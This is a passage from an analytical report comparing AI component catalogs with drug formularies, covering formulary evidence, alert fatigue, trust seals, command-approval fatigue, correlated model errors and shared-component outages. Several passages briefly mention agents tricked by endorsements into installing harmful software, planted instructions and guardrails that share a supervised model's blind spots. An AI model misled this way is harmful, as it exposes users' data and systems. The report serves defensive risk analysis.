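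| Original sepsis model | 1,500 past hospital stays | AUROC of about 0.63, give or take 0.06 | Deciding who had sepsis, and when |

The guardrail test takes the least work because the team can count flips without knowing the correct labels, and public collections supply harmful queries. At a minute each, someone could read the 109 changed cases in under two hours. The team would still need to know how many harmful queries the guardrail misses to begin with, because a filter that labels everything "safe" has a flip rate of zero.

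For the sepsis model, 1,500 stays would include about 100 sepsis cases, enough to show that Epic's range didn't apply. Michigan had that many stays in less than two weeks. Agreeing on a definition of sepsis and identifying cases in the records is harder, and takes clinicians and data staff whom a small hospital may not have. A hospital can also record a new model's scores without showing alerts until it has enough cases. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

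Tests this small are too small to reliably detect rare problems, though they can reveal large ones. If a model gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 1.5%. Detecting a change like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, from 0.3% to 0.7%, would take several thousand questions. An organisation running the same model in dozens of systems could justify that work more easily than a team building one assistant, but each team would still have to test with its own documents.

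## What does the record of approved-drug lists show?

Approved lists of drugs are much older than approved lists of software. A formulary is a list of drugs that a hospital, insurer or health system has approved for use or payment. The US military kept simple ones as early as the Revolutionary War, according to *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues, 2021). Researchers have spent decades studying how restricting a formulary affects patients, and AI catalogs have no comparable record. Most of those studies, however, concern lists that insurers restrict to save money.

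### How a formulary works

In a hospital, a committee of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators usually runs the formulary. The guidelines come from ASHP, the professional society for US hospital pharmacists, and recommend roughly this process:

1. A clinician applies to add a drug and declares any financial ties to drug companies. The manufacturer should play no part in the application.
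2. Reviewers summarise the published evidence in a standard document, giving the most weight to randomised trials and to analyses that combine them.
3. The committee adds the drug, rejects it or adds it with restrictions. Members with a conflict of interest may have to sit out the vote.
4. The hospital monitors how doctors use the drug and what adverse reactions follow. The committee can later restrict the drug or delete it.

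Some committees only advise; under UCSF Health's *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*, for example, the committee makes recommendations to the hospital's executive medical board. Hospitals also need a policy for doctors who want to use an unlisted drug. Ciccarello and colleagues advise committees to treat evidence dossiers from manufacturers "with the utmost caution", and Arconic's customers would have benefited from treating its evidence the same way.

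This process checks whether the product works and whether it is better than what is already on the list, two questions that most AI catalogs leave out.

An insurer's formulary determines which drugs the insurer will pay for. Before paying for an expensive arthritis drug, for example, the insurer may require the doctor to get its agreement (prior authorisation) or the patient to try a cheaper drug (step therapy). It may also limit the quantity, charge the patient more or exclude the drug altogether. Patients who can afford the drug may still buy it themselves, so an insurer's list is weaker than an allowlist. A hospital's list is closer to an allowlist because it largely determines what the pharmacy stocks.

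The two kinds of list overlap, since hospitals also consider cost and insurers restrict some drugs for safety. But *The Effect of Formulary Restrictions on Patient and Payer Outcomes* (Park, Raza and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 59 studies, and cost was the main reason for the restrictions in 48 of them.

### Lists meant to save money

Park and colleagues reviewed 59 US studies of prior authorisation and step therapy, published from 2005 to early 2017, and counted how often each outcome got better or worse under the restrictions. Only one study was a randomised trial. Another 48 were retrospective observational studies, which use existing records, and the rest used other non-randomised designs.

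| Outcome | Results | Most common direction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 46 | Lower in 42 |
| Pharmacy costs | 42 | Lower in 35 |
| Other medical costs | 24 | Higher in 16 |
| Hospital stays | 17 | More in 11 |
| Taking medication as prescribed | 17 | Worse in 12 |
| Clinical outcomes | 12 | Worse in 11 |

Counting directions, as the last row does, is a crude method because it gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one. Only 47 of the 83 unfavourable results for patients and payers were statistically significant. Novartis, a drug company, paid for the review and employed all five of its authors, and drug companies lose sales when insurers restrict their products. The findings on drug use and pharmacy costs are more convincing because they are consistent and expected.

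Lower pharmacy costs didn't always mean lower total costs. Of the 20 studies that also measured medical or total costs, only four found that both pharmacy and total costs fell.

Chambers, Rane and Neumann (2016), in *The Impact of Formulary Drug Exclusion Policies on Patients and Healthcare Costs*, reviewed a stricter kind of policy, in which an insurer or health system removes a drug from its list and patients have to switch. Of the 21 policies with results for patients, 6 had positive effects, 6 had negative effects and 9 made no difference. Of the 19 with results for overall costs, 14 reduced them and 4 increased them. Another drug company, Bayer, funded this review, but the review's conclusions were more favorable to restrictions than those of Park and colleagues.

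Results differed by condition. Excluding drugs for high blood pressure harmed patients in one of seven studies, while excluding drugs for acid reflux harmed them in three of four. When a large insurer stopped covering the reflux drug esomeprazole, it saved $177 per patient on prescriptions over six months but spent $450 more on other care. There are too few studies to rank conditions reliably, but the results suggest that two drugs that look interchangeable to an insurer can affect patients differently.

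*Policies that restrict reimbursement on some drugs to ensure better use* (2010), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, has a stronger basis. It included 29 studies that tracked outcomes over time before and after a policy changed, 12 of them with a comparison group. Restrictions on acid reducers and common painkillers cut drug spending without increasing the use of other health services. Restrictions on newer antipsychotics didn't reduce drug spending, and they interrupted people's treatment and increased their use of other services.

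Cochrane's result for acid reducers seems to conflict with the one from Chambers and colleagues. One possible reason is that many of the policies Cochrane reviewed let doctors apply for an exception, while the exclusions Chambers and colleagues studied forced patients to switch. Another is that Cochrane mostly inferred patients' health from their use of doctors and hospitals, which may miss people whose heartburn gets worse but who don't seek care. The two studies in Cochrane's review that measured health directly were inconclusive.

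Newer research hasn't settled the matter. *Pharmacy Formulary Restrictions* (2024), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found relatively few studies, and their designs were generally weak. According to the brief, a new systematic review would probably be inconclusive. The only randomised trial it found tested whether providing heart drugs free was better than charging the usual co-payments, so the trial provides little evidence about approved lists.

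Two studies in the AHRQ brief show how a short evaluation can mislead. Both examined limits on the daily dose of buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. One followed patients for four months and found a modest increase in relapses. The other followed patients for 18 months and found that relapses rose at first, then returned to their earlier level. An organisation that judged a new catalog by its first few months could similarly overestimate or underestimate its lasting effects.

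*The Clinical Impact of Formulary Restrictions* (Tkacz and Cheng, presented at a conference in November 2026) examined the records of 106 million US patients. In 2024, 14.1% of them had a claim rejected because the insurer didn't cover the drug or required prior authorisation. Among those the researchers followed up, 44.2% abandoned the treatment. For antipsychotics, 23.3% of the patients who abandoned treatment were later hospitalised, compared with 19.7% of those who eventually got the drug.

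The restriction may not have caused that difference. Tkacz and Cheng, who work for a health-data company, didn't adjust for how ill the patients were or whether they could afford to pay. Both groups they compared had faced a restriction, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. The abandonment rate is still useful because it shows how much a list's owner misses by counting only approvals. When a team's request is refused, the owner of an AI catalog should find out whether the team chose a listed component, bypassed the catalog or dropped the project.

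### Lists meant to make treatment safer

Hospital rules on antibiotics are a closer match for an AI catalog meant to improve safety. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which endanger other patients. Hospitals therefore restrict some antibiotics, often by requiring an infection specialist's approval, or advise doctors on what to prescribe.

Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* (2017) covers 221 studies of such measures, including 58 randomised trials. This evidence is much better than any evidence about insurers' lists.

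| Outcome | Without the measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to policy | 43% | 58% |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 11.0 days | About 9 days |
| Deaths | 11% | 11% |

Hospital stays were also about a day shorter. Cochrane has high confidence in the first two results in the table and moderate confidence in the finding on deaths. The measures clearly reduced unnecessary treatment, apparently without putting patients at risk. Their effect on resistant infections is much less certain because the results varied too widely.

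But the trials behind the rise from 43% to 58% mostly tested advice and feedback. Across the wider set of studies, restrictions also worked, and worked better when hospitals combined them with advice. Seven studies raised concerns that restrictions could delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and other doctors. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty, though the mechanism is plausible. *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* warns that restrictions may be risky in intensive care, where patients need antibiotics promptly. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* adds that requiring approval for some antibiotics may lead doctors to use more of the others, which can promote different kinds of resistance.

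One Spanish programme avoided the delay. *Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* describes a hospital where the pharmacy dispenses carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics, as soon as a doctor orders them. A specialist reviews the case that day or on the next working day. Almost all prescribers (97.9%) were satisfied with the programme.

An AI catalog could copy this practice of reviewing afterwards only in part. A day of an unnecessary antibiotic usually does limited damage to the patient, but the malicious LiteLLM releases could steal passwords as soon as they ran. Later review would make more sense when a component has already passed a malware check and a team wants to use it for something new, with its permissions limited until the review.

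### New Zealand's refusal to fund rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a COX-2 inhibitor, a new kind of arthritis painkiller expected to cause fewer stomach problems than older drugs. A trial published in 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger.

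New Zealand's drug-funding agency, PHARMAC, never paid for rofecoxib. Grocott and Metcalfe (2005), in *Going against the flow*, estimate that funding COX-2 inhibitors when Australia did would have caused 740 to 4,220 extra heart attacks, 330 to 1,900 of them fatal. The estimate is rough because it assumes that New Zealanders would have taken these drugs at the Australian rate, split evenly between rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib. It also doesn't subtract people who took the drugs anyway, at their own expense or through the country's accident insurer. Grocott worked for PHARMAC, and Metcalfe was a contractor there. But rofecoxib about doubled the risk of heart attack in a combined analysis of 18 trials, so limiting its use almost certainly prevented some heart attacks.

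PHARMAC's reasons were largely financial. Its clinical advisers at first saw no medical reason to keep these drugs off the list, but they thought the modest reduction in stomach complications didn't justify the extra cost. A quick economic analysis in 2002 supported that view. By the time PHARMAC formally refused in September 2003, its staff also knew of the growing concern about heart attacks.

New Zealand was therefore partly lucky, but its approach was also sound in principle. PHARMAC wanted a new drug to offer enough benefit over existing ones to justify its cost, so patients were less exposed to dangers that nobody had yet confirmed. An AI catalog could follow a similar rule by declining a second mail server that does nothing the first one can't. But the same caution also keeps out good products. Cochrane found that when health systems relaxed restrictions on statins and blood pressure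 drugs, appropriate use went up and total drug spending went down.

Australia began paying for COX-2 inhibitors in 2000. Its guidance reserved them for certain patients, such as those with a history of stomach problems, and discouraged routine use. Doctors wrote 800,000 prescriptions in the first 30 days, according to Grocott and Metcalfe. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* reports that the number of users peaked at about 250,000 in 2004, which suggests that doctors were not following the guidance and that it did little to limit demand.

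An organisation can also remove a drug from its formulary before a regulator acts. In January 2005, the US healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente told its pharmacies to stop dispensing another COX-2 inhibitor, Bextra, which the FDA still allowed (Los Angeles Times, *Kaiser Orders Ban on Arthritis Drug Bextra*). A Kaiser executive said Bextra had no unique benefits that outweighed its possible risks (California Healthline, *Kaiser Permanente Bans Use of Bextra Over Safety Concerns*). By July, the FDA had asked the manufacturer to suspend sales, partly because Bextra had no proven advantage over similar drugs (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2005). Kaiser could act on early evidence because its patients had alternatives, including low doses of celecoxib.

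### How medicine handles combinations

Regulators mostly approve drugs one at a time, but many patients take several. When a company combines two drugs in one pill, a US rule, 21 CFR 300.50, requires each drug to contribute to the claimed effect. The combination must also be safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need both. The closest equivalent in an AI catalog is a template whose owner has tested all its components together.

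For drugs in separate pills, the main check happens when a doctor prescribes them. The hospital's software compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs and shows the doctor an alert if its database lists an interaction. Nobody has to test every combination on the formulary in advance. A team likewise needs to check an agent's tools when it combines them.

Clinicians override most of these drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the available studies and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

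Overriding an alert can be appropriate, since a doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to watch for it, or the patient may have taken both drugs for years. In the studies reviewed by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, experts judged anywhere from none to 95% of interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classified as appropriate 68.2% of 496 overrides by the US primary care staff who dismissed alerts most often. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

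Many drug-interaction alerts are unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners caused 49.8% of the alerts, so correcting a single rule might have removed nearly half.

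Making drug alerts harder to dismiss does not always stop doctors from overriding them. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. The requirement was an improvement on letting doctors click "ignore", because they at least heard the objection first.

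Hospitals almost everywhere use software that alerts doctors to drug interactions, but there is little evidence that the alerts protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the plausible range ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts could reduce harm, have no effect or increase it.

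Developers would probably ignore warnings about agent tools too if they were as imprecise as drug alerts. Most of SkillReact's flags were false alarms, so a developer who saw every one would soon learn to dismiss them. O'Sullivan and colleagues list common remedies for drug alerts, such as limiting them to serious interactions and using the patient's own test results. For an agent, the equivalent is to check what data a tool is about to send and to whom.

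Restricting one drug can also create bad combinations. Park and colleagues cite a study of pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. Patients whose insurers required prior authorisation for it had 59.8% higher odds of interactions involving their other drugs or illnesses, probably because some of them ended up on substitutes that suited them less well. A catalog owner who removes a tool should check what teams will replace it with and how the replacement fits with their other tools.

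### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drugs and AI components differ in ways that matter for approval.

| | Approved drug | Component for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same substance in every pack | The publisher may change the code, model or tool descriptions |
| Evidence before approval | Trials in patients | Mostly scans and code review |
| Limits on use | Dose and length of treatment | Often none on how many times an agent can call a tool |
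| Who decides on each use | A prescriber who can examine the patient | Often the agent, once a team has installed the tool |
| Reports of harm | National reporting systems | No system of similar reach |
| Deliberate sabotage | Rare | Common enough in public marketplaces to need constant screening |

Every row favours drugs, so even a good result for formularies would be weak evidence that AI catalogs prevent harm.

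Medicine's safeguards also have large gaps. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* examined which illnesses and other medicines disqualified arthritis patients from 14 trials of rofecoxib. Trials can't show how a drug affects the patients they exclude, and testing a guardrail without the documents it will process in use has the same problem. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that over 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Voluntary reports make it especially hard to detect an increase in something common, such as heart attacks. More than 80 million people took rofecoxib before Merck withdrew it.

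A team can run the same test on a software component a thousand times without endangering a patient, and can record every action an agent takes. With these tests and records, a catalog's owner could detect some kinds of harm much sooner than a drug regulator can. The owner can also block a bad component across the organisation within minutes, provided the systems check the catalog each time they run.

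The lessons about people's behaviour carry over best, because they don't depend on how a drug works. Australian doctors prescribed beyond the guidance because a new product was attractive and the guidance was easy to ignore, and developers face a similar temptation with a popular agent tool. Doctors dismiss alerts that are usually wrong, and there is no reason to expect programmers to be more patient. The antibiotic studies suggest that a catalog's reviewers would do more good if they also advised teams on what to build.

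The value of a long track record carries over least well from drug lists to component catalogs. Ten years of experience with a blood pressure drug still apply to the next patient because the substance hasn't changed. An agent tool's record covers only the versions that were used, so an owner who treats a component as proven after years on the list needs to know how much of the current version existed during those years.

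## Do catalogs speed up delivery, and does the total harm rise or fall?

Catalogs probably save some teams time, but the best survey evidence is about internal developer platforms, the shared systems that a company's teams use to build, test and launch software. These platforms often include ready-made workflows for common jobs such as setting up a database. A component catalog can be one part of a platform, so the surveys are a rough guide to what a catalog might do.

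### Platform users report better work and less stable software

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, runs a yearly survey of people who work in software. DORA (2024) compared respondents who used an internal platform with those who didn't.

| Outcome | Platform users compared with others |
|---|---|
| Individual productivity | 8% higher |
| Team performance | 10% higher |
| Organisation's overall delivery and operations performance | 6% higher |
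| Throughput (how many changes teams release, and how fast) | 8% lower |
| Change stability (how rarely changes fail or need rework) | 14% lower |

People who used platforms felt more productive, even though changes took longer to reach users. DORA suggests that the delay arises because a platform sends each change through more systems, such as security checks and automated tests, and every handoff adds time. Respondents who had to use the platform for everything reported 6% lower throughput, so a mandatory catalog might also slow delivery slightly.

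DORA offers three possible explanations for the drop in stability. Teams may release riskier changes because the platform lets them undo mistakes quickly. The platform may be bad at catching faulty changes. Or companies may have built platforms because their software was already unstable. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison group was also small and perhaps unusual, since 89% of respondents used a platform.

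A year later, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) compared better platforms with worse ones, scoring each on 12 characteristics. Respondents with better platforms reported higher productivity and better products. Their throughput was modestly higher this time, but their instability was slightly higher too. The change in throughput doesn't show that platforms improved between the surveys, because the two reports made different comparisons. DORA also now describes its results as comparisons between people instead of "effects".

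DORA interprets the extra instability as risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks because they feel protected. It considers this a manageable trade-off, since a good platform makes failures easy to fix. That is reasonable for a web page that breaks for ten minutes, but much less so for the complaints assistant, because nobody can recall a private email once the assistant has sent it to a stranger.

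Heavy users of AI reported more friction in organisations with high-quality platforms. DORA guesses that those platforms were blocking inappropriate uses. If so, some of the friction is a safety measure, and a catalog owner who removed all of it could increase harm.

DORA's 2026 report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, mainly explains how to calculate financial returns, but it also describes developers writing code faster with AI and then waiting for manual security reviews. Approved components might shorten that queue, but another could form at a later step. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated build and test runs in August 2026. Activity on unfinished features had grown 40% since the first quarter, yet most teams weren't shipping faster.

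### Who saves time when a catalog shares a review

DORA's outcomes don't include the time between a team requesting a component and being allowed to use it, which is the wait a catalog is meant to shorten. Microsoft's story about a team that shipped before lunch describes a single project. A company could measure its own wait from the dates on its request tickets.

Suppose a proper review of a mail server takes five working days and 20 teams want the server. If each team would have done its own review, one shared review saves 19 × 5 = 95 days. If only five teams would have done one, it saves 4 × 5 = 20 days, and the other 15 teams get a review they would have skipped.

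The teams that save the most time are therefore often not the ones that become safer. Careful teams get the same check sooner. The safety gain goes to careless teams, which get a check they would not have had and may lose time if they have to wait for the catalog. An organisation that reports only the days saved is counting the benefit to teams that were already careful.

### Untrustworthy websites were keener on a trust seal

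Approval can also mislead people if untrustworthy suppliers seek it. In the 2000s, many websites paid a company called TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

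| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter rival | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people the offerer least wants because they know something about themselves that the offerer can't see. A dishonest site has a lot to gain from a seal, and can get one as easily as an honest site if the certifier mostly takes applicants at their word, as TRUSTe did.

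A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, since TRUSTe may have improved the sites it certified while attracting sites that were worse than average to begin with.

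The study has other weaknesses. SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were mostly about disclosing how a site used personal data, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Complicated sites also have more ways to fail an automated test, although the result was weaker but still held when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

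BBBOnLine's better record could be luck, since 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy and about 7 would have been at the ordinary rate. BBBOnLine required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and evaluated them in detail, but it built up a backlog and later closed the programme to new applicants. A catalog with thorough reviews may run into the same problem.

Adverse selection is a bigger danger for public marketplaces, where publishers apply for badges and attackers have the most to gain from getting one. TrendAI's finding there is milder than Edelman's, since verified MCP servers had about as many flaws as unverified ones, not more. A company's own catalog is less exposed if its staff choose which components to propose.

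### Do people check less after an approval?

Edelman's results show which sites obtain a seal, but not whether visitors became careless. Some evidence suggests that visitors trusted the seals. One TRUSTe customer credited its seal with an increase in registrations, and a study Edelman cites found that online merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. But people can trust a seal and still check a site before entering their credit card details.

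Coding agents show how checking declines. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

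Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline.

A person who approves commands for hours provides little protection, and fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. They missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, and many of them may not have recognised the commands as dangerous. The later decline could also be partly sensible, because someone who has watched an agent behave well 50 times has some reason to relax.

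People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety. Still, an organisation that wants people to check the whole system might do better to ask them one question about the finished design than 50 about single actions.

This evidence doesn't directly test the critics' claim that teams examine a system less carefully when its parts come from an approved list. The prompts show that people who approve often catch little, which makes the claim plausible. A direct test would give developers the same component, with a flaw planted in it, and tell half of them that a security team had approved it. If fewer developers in that half found the flaw, approval would be making them check less carefully.

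The trust transfer tests come close to that experiment for agents. An endorsement made the agents far more likely to install harmful software. Agents may therefore need more protection than their developers do against being misled by the word "approved" in a catalog entry.

### More systems at lower risk

A simple formula shows when growth in the number of systems outweighs a fall in the risk of each one:

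total harm = number of systems × chance of an incident × severity of an incident

Suppose a company runs 100 systems, each with a 4% chance of an incident in a year. It can expect 100 × 0.04 = 4 incidents a year. A catalog then halves the risk to 2%, but it makes building so easy that the company soon has 300 systems. It can now expect 300 × 0.02 = 6 incidents a year, even though each system is safer.

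Total harm stays the same if the number of systems grows exactly as much as the harm per system shrinks. If severity doesn't change and the catalog cuts the risk by a share r, the break-even point is:

new number of systems ÷ old number = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

| Cut in risk per system | Growth that cancels it out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as many systems |
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
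| 90% | 10 times |

A catalog that only removes bad components may be near the top of this table. If bad components cause 30% of incidents and vetting prevents 80% of those, the risk per system falls by 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%. About a third more systems would cancel out that reduction. Google's approved libraries are at the other extreme, because they cut cross-site scripting so sharply that no realistic growth in the number of websites would have cancelled the gain for that type of flaw.

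Auto mode also appears to reduce total harm by a wide margin. Among the companies that adopted it, its users ship about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic. Suppose dangerous commands also rose by 25%, from 1,000 to 1,250. At the rates in Hyrax's report, human approval would let through 864 of the original 1,000, while the classifier would let through about 138 of the 1,250. This estimate is rough because the test commands may not resemble those in daily work, and busy developers may have been the first to switch. But it shows that total harm can fall even as work speeds up if a good automatic check replaces a poor human one.

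Severity matters as much as probability. If the company's 300 systems could reach only the folders they needed, and this halved the damage from a typical incident, six incidents would do as much harm as three did before. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage even from faults that reviewers missed.

Output can grow fast enough to reach the break-even point. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases in response to growth that came from AI coding tools rather than a catalog.

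### What the extra systems replace

A catalog can be worthwhile even if it leads to more incidents, because the extra systems also do useful work. In the example, 200 more systems bring two more incidents a year. The expansion is worthwhile if the average new system's yearly benefit is more than one-hundredth of the harm from an incident. But that calculation counts everyone's gains and losses equally, even though the customers whose complaints leak are not the people who save time.

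Some of the new systems also replace unapproved tools that were already causing harm unnoticed. Suppose that k of the 200 new systems replace such tools, each of which had a 4% chance of an incident a year. The company then had 4 + 0.04k incidents a year before the catalog, although it may have known about only four. That equals the later total of six when k is 50, so total harm falls if more than a quarter of the new systems replace unapproved tools. If the unapproved tools were twice as risky, the break-even point would be 25 replacements.

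There is evidence that people use unapproved tools when the official ones disappoint them, but it doesn't give a value for k. DORA's 2026 report cites research from an MIT project in which employees turned to consumer AI apps for help their companies' systems didn't provide. DORA's 2025 report warns that when a central team imposes rigid standards without listening to developers, they often resort to unofficial workarounds. Both reports suggest that a catalog replaces unapproved tools only if its components are good enough that people want them. A company could estimate k by searching its network records for unapproved AI services before the catalog opens and again a year later.

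### One fault in 300 systems

The formula gives an average, which can hide the risk of all the systems failing at once. Suppose the 300 systems use different components, and each has a separate 2% chance of failing in a year. Now suppose they all rely on the same approved component, which has a 2% chance in a year of a fault that brings down all of them.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
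| Average number of failures a year | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.2% | 98% |
| Chance that all 300 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 2% |

With separate faults, the company would have 12 or fewer failures in about 99 years out of 100, and its staff could deal with them one at a time. If the fault were shared, there would usually be no failures, but occasionally all its systems would fail at once. The damage could then be far more than 300 times that of a single failure, because the company would have no working system to fall back on and too few people to make repairs.

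A shared component can also have a misleadingly good record. With a shared component, the company has a 90% chance of going five years without a failure (0.98 to the fifth power). With separate faults, it would have seen about 30 failures in that time and learned something from each. A manager comparing the two records would pick the shared component, even though the average harm is the same.

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how a reputable product can fail many customers at once without an attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update to software that customers had installed to protect their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

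Heavy use can make a shared service less reliable. Smith (2026), in *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure*, describes five incidents in one month at GitHub, where many companies store and build their code, and links them to growth in its automated build service and AI coding assistant. The chance of an incident in the harm formula may therefore rise with the number of systems, so tripling that number could more than triple the harm.

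No individual team has much reason to worry about correlated failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with a formal account of the problem in 2021. In their account, a shared decision method can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet its correlated failures can leave society worse off than if each had used its own, less accurate method. In a company, only the catalog's owner can see how many teams depend on one part, so the owner is the person placed to notice the problem.

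### Different models can make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to approve several components for each job, but this may work less well for AI models than for mail servers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

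| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that approves the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than one that approves a good model and a mediocre one.

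Correlated errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. When the grader and the graded model made the same mistake, the grader marked the wrong answer as right. A guardrail could fail in the same way if it is built on a model similar to the one it supervises.

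*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how little a crowd of identical models adds. Ten agents running on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

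The ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. As a group, they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2%).

Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even those with nothing in common.

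*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one should expect, and that two unrelated models will both fail on hard questions. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only matching wrong answers, though some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The studies are also about knowledge and forecasting. Two models that give the same wrong answer in a quiz may still respond very differently to a planted instruction, as models did in several of the agent tests.

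### Fixing a shared part everywhere at once

Defenders of catalogs reply that a shared component spreads repairs as well as faults. DORA's 2024 report notes that when a platform gains a new capability, every team using it gets that capability with almost no extra work. The same is true of a security fix. If 300 teams had each written their own mail server, nobody would know where all the flaws were.

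An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a flaw does harm each day it stays open. With separate components, about 6 of the 300 systems develop a flaw each year, and each takes 30 days to find and fix, for 180 system-days of exposure. With a shared component, there is a 2% chance each year that all 300 systems are exposed, but the owner fixes them in a day. The average exposure is 0.02 × 300 × 1 = 6 system-days, or one-thirtieth as much. Even the worst case, 300 system-days, is less than twice the exposure of an ordinary year with separate components.

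That calculation holds only if harm builds up slowly. Quickly removing the malicious LiteLLM releases protected only people who hadn't yet installed them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A fast fix is therefore more useful against a flaw that nobody has exploited yet than against an update that does damage as soon as it is installed.

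Releasing updates in stages reduces the second danger. If the company's catalog sends a new version to 10 of the 300 systems and waits a day, a version that crashes right away takes down 10 systems instead of 300. Security fixes again need a faster route, but one that still includes a short trial on a few machines.

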